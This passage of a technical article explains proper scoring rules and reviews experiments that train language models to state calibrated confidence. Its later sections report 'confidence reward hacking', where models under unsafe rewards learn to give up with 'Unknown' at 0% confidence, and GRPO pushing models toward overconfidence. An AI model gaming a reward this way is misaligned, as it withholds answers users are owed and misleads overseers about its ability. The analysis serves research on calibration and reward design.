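This is a straight line in q. It rises if p is above 0.5 and falls if p is below 0.5, so the best report is always 100% or 0%. A model that is 51% sure should claim to be certain. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, use this *linear score* as their example of a rule that rewards *hedging*, by which they mean reporting anything other than what you believe. (In everyday English, of course, claiming certainty is the opposite of hedging.)

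The *logarithmic score* is strictly proper. Its penalty is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where ln is the natural logarithm. The slope of the average penalty is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the penalty is lowest at q = p. The three rules compare as follows for a model that is 70% sure:

| Report | Brier penalty (lower is better) | Logarithmic penalty (lower is better) | Linear payment (higher is better) |
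|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.70 |

The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, but the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. The logarithmic penalty for a wrong answer is 2.3 at 90% confidence, 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%. A single wrong answer at 100% confidence makes the average penalty infinite.

This harshness has some merit. A model that says 99.9% instead of 99% is claiming to make a tenth as many mistakes. On average, the logarithmic score penalizes that exaggeration about 87 times as much as saying 50.9% instead of 50%, while the Brier score penalizes both equally.

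In training, however, a few very large penalties can outweigh everything else the model did. Developers can prevent this by limiting the range of confidence before scoring it, as Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) do in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, suggest limits of 1/203 and 202/203, which cap the penalty at about 5.3. But all reports above 99.5% then get the same score.

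*Pretraining* already uses logarithmic scoring. A language model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that minimising this penalty tends to make those probabilities calibrated. But they are probabilities of words, and a model can predict text well without being able to say how often its own answers are right.

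### How to construct any proper rule

There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, and a single recipe produces them. Start with a *convex* curve G(p), which is one that bends upwards like a hanging chain, for p between 0 and 1. Write G′(q) for its slope at q. Then pay a forecaster who reports q

- G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q) if the answer is right
- G(q) − qG′(q) if the answer is wrong.

If the forecaster believes p and reports q, the average payment is G(q) + (p − q)G′(q), which is the height at p of the line tangent to the curve at q. Choosing a report therefore means choosing a tangent line, and the forecaster wants the one that is highest at p. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above the curve, so no tangent is higher at p than the one that touches the curve there, which is the line for an honest report.

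For the Brier score, negated to make it a reward, the curve is G(p) = −p(1 − p). At 0.9 the curve has height −0.09 and slope 0.8. The tangent there has height −0.09 − 0.2 × 0.8 = −0.25 at 0.7, which is the expected reward for a model that is 70% sure but reports 90%.

The recipe produces every proper rule, apart from some technical exceptions involving infinite scores. For any fixed report, the average score is p times the score for a right answer plus 1 − p times the score for a wrong one, which is a straight line in p. Under a proper rule, an honest forecaster's average score is always on the highest of these lines, and the upper edge of the lines is convex. If that edge has a straight stretch, all the reports along it tie, and the rule is proper but not strictly proper.

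According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy gave a general description in 1956 of proper rules for finite sets of outcomes. Savage developed the theory in 1971 as a foundation for subjective probability, and Gneiting and Raftery later gave a complete version.

The shape of the curve determines how much misreporting lowers the expected score at each confidence level. The Brier curve bends equally everywhere, so a 10-point exaggeration lowers the expected score by the same amount from 50% as from 85%. The logarithmic curve bends more sharply towards 0 and 1, which is why exaggerating 99% lowered the expected score so much.

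### Calibrated but uninformative

The model in the first section's calibration example got 67 of 100 questions right. It could have cut its ECE to zero by reporting 67% confidence in every answer, but that would have worsened its Brier score.

To see why, group the answers by reported confidence. Let w be a group's share of the answers, q its reported confidence and r its accuracy, and let R be the accuracy over all answers. The average Brier score is then

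Σ w(q − r)² − Σ w(r − R)² + R(1 − R).

The first sum is calibration error, with squared gaps where ECE has plain ones. The second, which forecasters call *resolution*, measures how informative the confidence is, meaning how far the groups differ from one another in accuracy. The last term, *uncertainty*, depends only on the overall accuracy. For the model in the example:

| What the model reports | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
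|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 70% or 50%, as in the example | 0.013 | 0.036 | 0.221 | 0.198 |
| 67% for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.221 | 0.221 |
| 80%, 70% or 30%, the true accuracy of each group | 0 | 0.036 | 0.221 | 0.185 |

Always stating the base rate is perfectly calibrated, but it scores worse than the somewhat overconfident original because it no longer separates good answers from bad ones. Brier's own example shows the same effect. It rained on 3 of 10 occasions, and a forecast of 30% every time would have scored 0.21, while the actual forecasts scored 0.095. (Brier's published figures are twice as large, because they also count the error on "no rain".)

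The table also shows the terms as differences between scores, which is how *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives them. Calibration error is how much the score would improve if the model's figures were corrected (0.198 − 0.185), and resolution is how much better the corrected figures score than the base rate (0.221 − 0.185). *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every strictly proper score splits in a similar way.

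Calibration error is the easier of the two to fix. In a longer series of 85 forecasts that Brier examined, it rained only half the time when forecasters had said 80% to 100%. Anyone who knew this could have read "90%" as "50%". Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can always repair calibration in principle but cannot improve resolution. If a right answer and a wrong one received the same confidence, they will still share the same confidence after correction.

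The split depends on grouping answers by reported confidence. If a model reports a different confidence for every answer, such as 80.1% for one and 80.2% for the next, each answer is its own group with an accuracy of 0% or 100%. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that resolution and uncertainty then cancel, and the whole score counts as calibration error. Evaluators therefore have to group similar reports, and the result depends somewhat on how they do it.

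Brier scores are also hard to compare across different sets of questions. In the first section's worked example, 57% of the disputed answers were right, compared with 89% of the others. A model that reported those percentages as its confidence would be calibrated on both sets, but its Brier score would be about 0.245 on the disputed answers and 0.10 on the others. A worse Brier score after pushback is therefore not evidence that pushback harmed calibration.

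No single score represents knowing nothing, either. On the 100 questions above, reporting 50% every time scores 0.25, while reporting 90% every time scores 0.274. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that no proper score that averages over individual forecasts can give all constant forecasts the same result.

### A proper score as a set of bets

Kalai and colleagues approach the incentive from a different direction, with a quiz that does not ask for probabilities. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold that the model knows in advance. Answering with probability p of being right earns, on average,

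p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is above t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. With t = 0, mistakes are free, and the quiz becomes the correctness-only reward, under which a guess is never worse than admitting ignorance.

Kalai and colleagues asked 4,326 factual questions of four frontier models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and told them the stakes. The models abstained more as the stakes rose, but not enough. At stakes equivalent to losing 3 or 9 points per mistake, all four had negative scores and would have done better by never answering.

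A single quiz shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below t. To get the actual figure, we can have the model state a confidence c and let a referee play the quiz for it at every threshold, answering when t is below c and abstaining when t is above c. If the model is 70% sure but states 90%, the referee also answers at thresholds between 70% and 90%, where answering loses points on average. If it states 50%, the referee abstains at thresholds between 50% and 70%, where answering would have gained points on average. Stating 70% avoids both mistakes, so it gives the model its highest expected score.

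Adding up the results requires deciding how much each threshold counts. Tan and colleagues show that any positive weighting gives a strictly proper rule, as long as the totals stay finite. With weight 2(1 − t), the total for a right answer is

∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − c)²,

and for a wrong answer it is

−∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c².

This reward gives 1 point if the answer is right and subtracts the Brier penalty either way. The point does not depend on c, so it doesn't change the best confidence to report for a given answer, but it does affect which answer is worth giving. Stating 90% confidence when the true probability is 70% lowers the average reward by 0.04, the same amount as in the Brier calculation.

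Wu and colleagues obtain a version of the logarithmic score by giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. More generally, Schervish showed in 1989 that, under mild conditions, any proper rule for a yes-or-no outcome is a weighted mix of such bets.

Choosing a scoring rule therefore means deciding which thresholds matter. Someone might follow a restaurant tip at 60% confidence but want 99% before trusting a drug dose. If the model will mostly answer questions like the one about the drug dose, there is a good case for a rule that puts more weight on high thresholds.

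### What the theory assumes

For honest confidence to be the best report, someone has to be able to check the outcome accurately. Suppose a grader marks 10% of right answers wrong and 10% of wrong answers right. A model that is 80% sure of its answer then has a 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% chance of being marked right. Its best report is 74%, because the score depends on the grader's mark. For many questions about ethics, taste or the distant future, there may be no outcome to check.

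The theory also assumes that the forecaster maximises its average score. People who dislike risk may prefer to report a confidence closer to 50%, where the Brier penalty is 0.25 whether they are right or wrong. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* argues that you need to know a person's whole attitude to uncertainty before you can use a proper rule to learn what they believe. For a language model, the training algorithm does the maximising, so the assumption holds only if the algorithm raises the average reward and gets close to the maximum.

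Honest confidence is the best report only if the forecaster has no other stake in it. If the Brier reward came with a bonus of k times the stated confidence, perhaps because raters like answers that sound sure, the best report would rise from p to p + k/2 (up to a maximum of 100%). With k = 0.2, a model that is 70% confident would do best to report 80%. The results of Leng and colleagues suggest that preference training can easily introduce such a bonus. Adding a proper score to that training would reduce the exaggeration but not remove it.

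A proper scoring rule guarantees that honesty is the best report only if the report does not affect the outcome. If a doctor forecasts complications and the hospital changes the treatment in response, the forecast affects its own score. Forecasts that feed into decisions require a different theory, and Chen and Kash study them in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*. A model's stated confidence could similarly influence what a user says next. Unlike a weather forecaster, the model also has some control over the outcome, because it chooses the answer that its confidence refers to.

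Even when all these conditions hold, a proper rule makes it best to report the confidence you actually have, however bad the reasoning behind it. A model's written answer is either right or wrong, and Damani and colleagues note that any probability between 0 and 1 reflects the limits of the model's information and computation. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) splits the average penalty into a part due to the uncertainty that remains after the best possible use of the available information and a part due to using that information badly.

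In the Volga example, the objection justified lowering the model's confidence from 80% to 57%. Suppose the model overreacts and comes to believe 30%. If it reports that belief, its average penalty on such answers is 0.245 + 0.073 = 0.318, where 0.073 is the extra penalty from overreacting. Over many such conversations, reporting 57% would earn the highest average reward based on real outcomes, and training might eventually teach the model to weigh objections better. But as long as the model believes 30%, that is its honest report, and it would expect any other figure to score worse.

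## Does training on scoring rules make language models calibrated?

A proper scoring rule gives honest confidence the best expected score, but training still has to get the model to report it. Several groups have tried this on small open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), using four main methods. RLCR ("reinforcement learning with calibration rewards") comes from Damani and colleagues. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) trains the model's confidence without changing its answers. Wu and colleagues use "behaviorally calibrated" training. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR to several answers at once.

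| Method | What earns reward | Does it train the answer too? | Main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR (Damani and colleagues) | A right answer, minus the Brier penalty | Yes | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Rewarding Doubt (Bani-Harouni and colleagues) | The logarithmic score of the confidence | No | Llama 3 8B |
| Behavioral calibration (Wu and colleagues) | The same as RLCR, or a logarithmic version | Yes | Qwen3-4B |
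| Several answers (Puri and colleagues) | The number of right answers out of three, minus the average Brier penalty | Yes | Qwen3-8B |

Training on scoring rules usually reduced calibration error a lot on questions like those in the training data, with little or no loss of accuracy. The gains were smaller and uneven on unfamiliar questions.

### RLCR

The RLCR reward is the one that the previous section derived by adding up bets. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model honestly reports p, the average reward is

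p(1 − (1 − p)²) − (1 − p)p² = p².

Since p² rises with p, the answer most likely to be right also has the highest expected reward. If a model gives the Volga an 80% chance and the Danube a 10% chance, and reports those confidences honestly, its expected reward is 0.64 for answering "Volga" and 0.01 for answering "Danube". The Brier penalty alone would not favor the likelier answer, because an absurd answer given with 0% confidence incurs no penalty (see the next section).

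RLCR does change how much the reward rises when answers improve. Raising the chance of being right from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Under the correctness-only reward, both add 0.10. In principle, then, RLCR rewards improvement on hard questions less, though accuracy hardly suffered in the experiments.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They deleted one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to doubt its answer. Each response contained reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence between 0 and 1. For comparison, they trained a second copy on the correctness-only reward, and then a separate network of the same size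 (a *classifier*) to predict when that copy was right. These are the results on 1,000 new questions with both paragraphs present:

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Correctness-only reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Correctness-only reward, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |

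(*AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

People quote the fall in ECE from 0.37 to 0.03, but 0.37 is a very weak baseline. It comes from a model trained only on correctness, which never had to state a confidence during training. The researchers got one afterwards by adding a sentence for the model to complete. The model gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90% to 100%, so its ECE equals its error rate of 37%.

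A model that always stated 62% confidence would have had an ECE of about zero and a Brier score of 0.235. RLCR scored 0.21, so most of its improvement over 0.37 was possible without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC of 0.69 indicates that it did learn to distinguish them to some degree. When paragraphs were missing from the test questions too, AUROC rose to 0.80, presumably because a missing paragraph is an easy clue to notice.

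The table also shows that ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correctness, lowered ECE on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37, because accuracy rose while confidence stayed near the ceiling. ECE got worse only on datasets the model had not trained on, rising from 0.40 to 0.46. These results only partly support the common claim that ordinary training harms calibration. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, the university's own account of the work, quotes Puri as saying that it "actively hurts" calibration. The claim holds better for AUROC, which fell to 0.50, so the model's confidence no longer helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

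In mathematics, RLCR improved calibration over the correctness-only reward but did not outperform the separate classifier. After training on 15,000 problems with numerical answers, ECE was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the correctness-only reward, at almost identical accuracy (72.7% and 72.9%). The classifier also reached an ECE of 0.10, and it separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67 for RLCR.

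RLCR did as well as the classifier when the researchers first showed the model 500 analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. But that version's accuracy outside mathematics was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR, because it often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt that told it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

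RLCR also improves calibration in other models, to varying degrees. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.09 when trained with RLCR, compared with 0.38 when trained with the correctness-only reward. The reduction was smaller for Qwen3-8B, from 0.36 to 0.23.

### Training the confidence alone

RLCR changes the answers and the confidence together, while Bani-Harouni and colleagues separate them. Their model first answers a trivia question, and the training procedure treats that answer as part of the prompt. The model then gives a confidence from 0 to 10, and only this number affects the reward, which is the logarithmic score with its extremes cut off. The model can't increase its reward by choosing a different answer, so the reward doesn't encourage deliberately bad answers.

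On the TriviaQA dataset, this training cut ECE from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. Counting how often an answer recurs over many attempts gave an ECE of 0.113 and an AUROC of 0.82. That method needs no training but takes much more computation per question. The gain from training again depended on the model. Llama 3.1 8B ended with an ECE of 0.026, Gemma 2 9B with 0.092, and Qwen2.5-7B with 0.130.

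Leaving the answers alone suits a developer who wants to keep a finished model's answers unchanged. But Damani and colleagues tried something similar on a model they had already trained only for correctness, using the Brier score instead of the logarithmic one. It reached an ECE of 0.08 on HotpotQA but an AUROC of only 0.53, so it had learned roughly how confident to be on average and very little about which answers to doubt. The difference may be because their starting model had already learned to claim near certainty about everything, which left reinforcement learning few varied responses to choose between.

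### Asking the model whether to answer

Wu and colleagues first tried a more direct approach, the quiz from the previous section. They put the threshold t in Qwen3-4B's prompt, varied it at random during training, and rewarded the model for answering only when its confidence was above t. The model refused about as often whatever t was, and it refused too often at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty.

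They then had the model state a confidence and averaged the reward over all thresholds, which gives the RLCR reward. They trained on competition mathematics and tested on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. Calibration error, measured with a smoothed version of ECE that needs no bins, was 0.177, compared with 0.560 for the correctness-only reward. Accuracy was slightly higher, at 39.5% compared with 36.1%. On the 2024 AIME, a competition closer to the model's level, the calibration error fell from 0.223 to 0.032.

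A result from Damani and colleagues suggests that the first approach did not fail just by chance. They gave a model a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer, and afterwards asked for its confidence. ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, hardly better than with the correctness-only reward. Like any reward with a single threshold, this one creates no incentive to distinguish 60% confidence from 95%.

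On BeyondAIME, the trained 4-billion-parameter model also separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than GPT-5 did (AUROC 0.90 against 0.71), although GPT-5 solved far more of the problems (68%). The comparison somewhat favors the small model, which had trained on similar problems, while GPT-5 was only prompted for its confidence. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn to judge its own attempts at a task it is poor at.

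The best-calibrated estimates in that experiment came from the *critic*, a second network whose output a user would never see. The training algorithm, PPO, uses the critic to predict how much reward a response will earn. With a correctness-only reward, that prediction is in effect a probability of being right, and its calibration error was 0.061.

### Several answers at once

A single confidence figure leaves open what the model thinks of the alternatives. When Damani and colleagues asked their RLCR model the same unfamiliar question repeatedly, it sometimes gave incompatible answers whose confidences added up to more than 100%. Puri and colleagues try to prevent this by having the model list three different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. They tested the method on medical diagnosis, HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, and short programming tasks. The table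 gives the ECE of the answer the model listed first, or of its only answer:

| Task | Correctness-only, one answer | RLCR, one answer | RLCR, three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| HotpotQA, paragraphs missing | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Programming | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.37 |

The accuracy results are also mixed. The first answer was less accurate than single-answer RLCR's on diagnosis (43% versus 55%) but more accurate on programming (48% versus 27%).

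The HotpotQA result arose because the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, which left no probability for all three answers being wrong. The right answer was among them less than 30% of the time. Smaller totals would have earned more reward, but the model produced them so rarely that training did not reinforce them.

A model that could already assign calibrated probabilities to several candidate answers, and to the possibility that all of them are wrong, would be better prepared for a user who names a rival answer. Puri and colleagues did not test this.

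### How far calibration carries over

Averaged over six datasets that it had not trained on, the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model had an ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the correctness-only model and 0.40 for the original. Accuracy was slightly higher too, at 56.2% against 53.9%. MIT EECS puts the reduction in calibration error at "up to 90 percent", which is about right for HotpotQA itself. On the new datasets the error roughly halved, and the average conceals a pattern that appears when the datasets are sorted by difficulty:

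| Dataset | RLCR accuracy | ECE, correctness-only | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12% | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45% | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| TriviaQA | 61% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91% | 0.09 | 0.30 |

RLCR improved calibration most where the model was often wrong, and made it worse on the easiest dataset, CommonsenseQA. Damani and colleagues reply that the correctness-only model looks well calibrated there by coincidence, since it reports 85% to 100% confidence on every question and is right about 90% of the time. This explains the correctness-only model's result, but not why RLCR was off by 30 points.

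The likely explanation is that the model's confidence changed far too little from one dataset to the next. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so it was at most 46% on SimpleQA and at least 61% on CommonsenseQA. Accuracy differed by 79 points between the two datasets, but if confidence was close to those limits, as one would expect of a model that is overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, it differed by only about 15. Much of what carried over would then be a tendency to report middling confidence, which works well on questions about as hard as the ones in training.

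Still, the model learned something more general than that. Its AUROC on CommonsenseQA was 0.73, against 0.50 for the correctness-only model, so even there it tended to give higher confidence to correct answers than to wrong ones, although its stated confidence was too low.

The other experiments fit this reading. The calibration of Bani-Harouni and colleagues' trivia-trained model improved greatly on medical exam questions (ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115) but not on CommonsenseQA (0.282 before and 0.293 after), though its AUROC rose on both. Wu and colleagues tested their mathematics model on SimpleQA, where its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46 and its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70. They conclude that calibration is a "meta-skill" that transfers independently of knowledge. The rise in AUROC partly supports them, but the model was still badly overconfident on SimpleQA, reporting about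 50% confidence on average and getting 6% of the answers right.

Why does anything carry over at all? Damani and colleagues suggest three reasons:

- The model writes out its doubts before it states a confidence.
- Its accuracy keeps changing during training, so it has to keep re-estimating its confidence and can't memorize a fixed pattern.
- One network produces both the answer and the confidence, so the confidence can draw on whatever the network computed while answering.

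To test whether writing out doubts improves calibration, they told the trained model to skip the analysis, and its ECE on the new datasets rose from 0.21 to 0.26. Adding the analysis to the model rewarded only for correctness lowered its ECE from 0.46 to 0.39. Writing out doubts therefore helps a little, but the reward has a much larger effect.

The evidence on the other two reasons is only indirect. Training confidence on a finished model, whose answers no longer changed, gave an AUROC of 0.57 on new datasets, compared with 0.68 for full RLCR. Like full RLCR, that model wrote out its doubts and used a single network, so the second reason could explain the gap, but so could the poor starting point.

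The third reason looks weaker, at least on its own. Bani-Harouni and colleagues compared their method with a probe, which also uses the network's internal activity while it answers. The probe was slightly better calibrated on trivia (0.019 against 0.023 for their method) but much worse on the medical questions (0.210 against 0.115). Access to internal activity was evidently not enough to make calibration transfer.

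### Guessing in current models, and the missing user

The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than the ones in these experiments, but some of them still guess. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from the independent evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't get right. The rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The published scores for Claude Fable 5.1 imply a rate of roughly 69%. It got 68% of all the questions right, and its net score of 46 (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) means that it got about 22% wrong.

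The firm calls this figure the "hallucination rate", but a high rate does not prove that a model is miscalibrated. The net score ignores refusals, so answering raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 50% sure. A perfectly calibrated model that answered in these cases would still get some wrong. The test also doesn't measure the model's confidence, and the rates don't show how each company trained its model. The rates do show that a leading model can decline most of the questions it would get wrong, and that the most accurate model on the test usually doesn't.

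All of these tests, from HotpotQA to AA-Omniscience, and the training data in all four projects consist of single questions, with no user objecting to the answer. A model could therefore learn to say 80% when it is right 80% of the time, and still drop to 30% when a user writes "No, that's wrong", because its reward never depended on what it said after an objection. Good calibration might carry over to conversations with objections, as it partly did to new datasets. But the RLCR model's confidence seems to have moved too little when the questions became harder or easier, so there is reason to doubt it would move by the right amount when a user disagrees.

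## How do scoring-rule rewards fail in training?

The RLCR reward gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier penalty. A developer who cares a lot about calibration might double the penalty. Reporting honest confidence would still be best for any given answer, because doubling the penalty doesn't change which confidence minimizes it on average. But a small model trained this way on difficult mathematics problems ended up getting almost none of them right.

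### Answering wrongly on purpose

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model honestly reports p. With the penalty doubled, the average reward is

p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p² − p,

which is negative when p is below 0.5. A model with a 40% chance of being right loses 0.08 on average by trying. If it writes "Unknown" with 0% confidence, the grader marks the answer wrong, but the penalty is zero because the model predicted exactly that. Giving up therefore earns more than an honest attempt. Tan and colleagues call this *confidence reward hacking*. These are the average rewards for an honest attempt under four rewards, where giving up always earns zero:

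| Chance of being right | RLCR | Point minus twice the Brier penalty | Point plus logarithmic score | Brier penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 | −0.16 |
| 40% | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 | −0.24 |
| 57% | 0.32 | 0.08 | −0.11 | −0.25 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 | −0.16 |

When the reward is only the Brier penalty, giving up earns more reward on average than any answer the model is unsure of. If the reward is instead one point for a correct answer plus the logarithmic score, giving up earns more on average than any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being correct.

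Tan and colleagues work out which rewards are safe from this. Write f(c) for the reward for a right answer at confidence c, and g(c) for a wrong one. Giving up never pays if:

- f′(c)/(1 − c) = −g′(c)/c at every c, which is what makes honest confidence the best report
- f never falls and g never rises as confidence goes up
- at the lowest confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

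The first condition implies that the average reward for an honest attempt grows at the rate f(p) − g(p) as p increases. The second means this gap never narrows as confidence rises, and the third means it starts at zero or above, so a better chance of being right never lowers the average reward. If we subtract k Brier penalties from the point for a right answer, a right answer at 0% confidence earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so the reward is safe only if k is at most 1. RLCR uses the largest safe penalty.

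No multiple of the logarithmic score is safe over the full range of confidence, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as confidence approaches zero. Tan and colleagues make the score safe over a narrower range by multiplying it by 1/ln 202 (about 0.19) and forbidding confidence below 1/203.

They then trained Qwen2.5-3B on each reward. The table shows accuracy on DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and on a version of HotpotQA with two source paragraphs removed at random. Removing paragraphs makes a question harder if they were relevant.

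| Reward | DeepMath, easy | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 53% | 42% | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Brier or logarithmic score alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Point minus twice the Brier penalty | 0% | 0% | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Point plus logarithmic score | 0% | 0% | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| RLCR | 51% | 40% | 63% | 42% | 20% |
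| Point plus 0.19 × logarithmic score | 53% | 43% | 63% | 42% | 21% |

On HotpotQA, the doubled penalty reduced the model's right answers by a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. In a sample from the last training step, the model answered one question in all eight attempts, with 60% or 70% confidence. On another question, it wrote "Unknown" or something similar in all eight attempts, with 0% confidence.

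The collapse on DeepMath was more complete than the theory requires. Correctness-only training reached 53% on the easy problems, so at least some must have been worth attempting. My best guess is that the model collapsed early in training, when giving up may have earned more reward than attempting an answer on nearly every problem. Once all the responses in a group say "Unknown" with 0% confidence, they earn the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from.

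Models don't always learn to exploit the loophole. On BigMath, an easier set, the doubled penalty lowered accuracy by less than half a point, even on hard problems, where the model was right only 32% of the time. Qwen3-4B did not exploit it on DeepMath either. A successful run on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe.

Calibration measures can completely hide a model's failure to answer questions, because an answer of "Unknown" at 0% confidence is a perfect forecast and improves the average. Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, got no questions right after training on the logarithmic score alone, but its ECE was 0.005. With the doubled Brier penalty, its accuracy was 30%, compared with 42% for RLCR, yet it had the better Brier score (0.12 against 0.21) and the better AUROC (0.90 against 0.73). Anyone who trains on these rewards also has to check accuracy, preferably by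 question difficulty.

Even a safe reward may give the model little incentive to attempt hard questions. Under RLCR, an attempt with a 10% chance of success earns an average reward of 0.01 if the model reports its confidence honestly. This may be why Qwen3-4B gave up on 25% of the hard HotpotQA questions after RLCR training, compared with 6% after correctness-only training. Its accuracy fell only from 21% to 19%.

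Safe rewards also differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence relative to underconfidence. Tan and colleagues arrange them on a spectrum, with correctness-only at the overconfident end, RLCR in the middle, and a "Brier-log hybrid" at the underconfident end. For a stated confidence c, the hybrid gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, claiming 90% instead of 70% lowers the hybrid's average reward by 0.13, while claiming 50% lowers it by 0.05. Either claim lowers RLCR's average reward by 0.04.

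The best report is 70% under both rewards, so the difference between them matters only because training stops short of the best report. It did matter on HotpotQA, where Gemma's average confidence was 59 points above its accuracy with the correctness-only reward, 39 points above with the next reward on the spectrum, and 2 points above with the hybrid. RLCR was an exception to this order, leaving Gemma 6 points underconfident.

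Judging by the arithmetic, pushback would make hacking worse under an unsafe reward, though none of these experiments included a user who objects. A justified drop in confidence can leave a model with a higher expected reward for giving up than for answering. When an ordinary objection lowers its confidence in "the Volga" from 80% to 57%, a model trained on a point plus the logarithmic score would do better by replying "I don't know" at 0%. With the doubled Brier penalty, the same would be true at 48%, its confidence after an expert's objection. The model would then drop an answer that was still the most likely one, which an observer would probably call sycophancy. A safe reward would give it no incentive to do this.

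### Dividing by the spread of the group

Even when reporting honest confidence earns the most reward, training may not teach the model to do it. In some of Tan and colleagues' runs, average confidence stayed at about 10% for hundreds of steps while accuracy kept improving. The model was probably using a 0–10 scale instead of 0–100. In one response, it wrote that its answer came directly from a source, then gave a confidence of 10. The problem mostly disappeared when they reran the training.

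GRPO has a more systematic fault, which comes from the last step of its standard version, dividing by the spread (standard deviation) of the group's rewards. Take an event with a 70% chance of happening, and a group of two responses, one forecasting 70% and the other 90%:

| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier reward for forecasting 70% | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
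| Brier reward for forecasting 90% | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| The 90% forecast, after subtracting the group average | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| The 90% forecast, after also dividing by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

Without GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, the 90% forecast would lose on average, so training would make it less likely. The division makes its small wins and large losses the same size. Since the wins are more frequent, training makes the overconfident forecast more likely. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, dividing leaves only the sign of the difference between the rewards.

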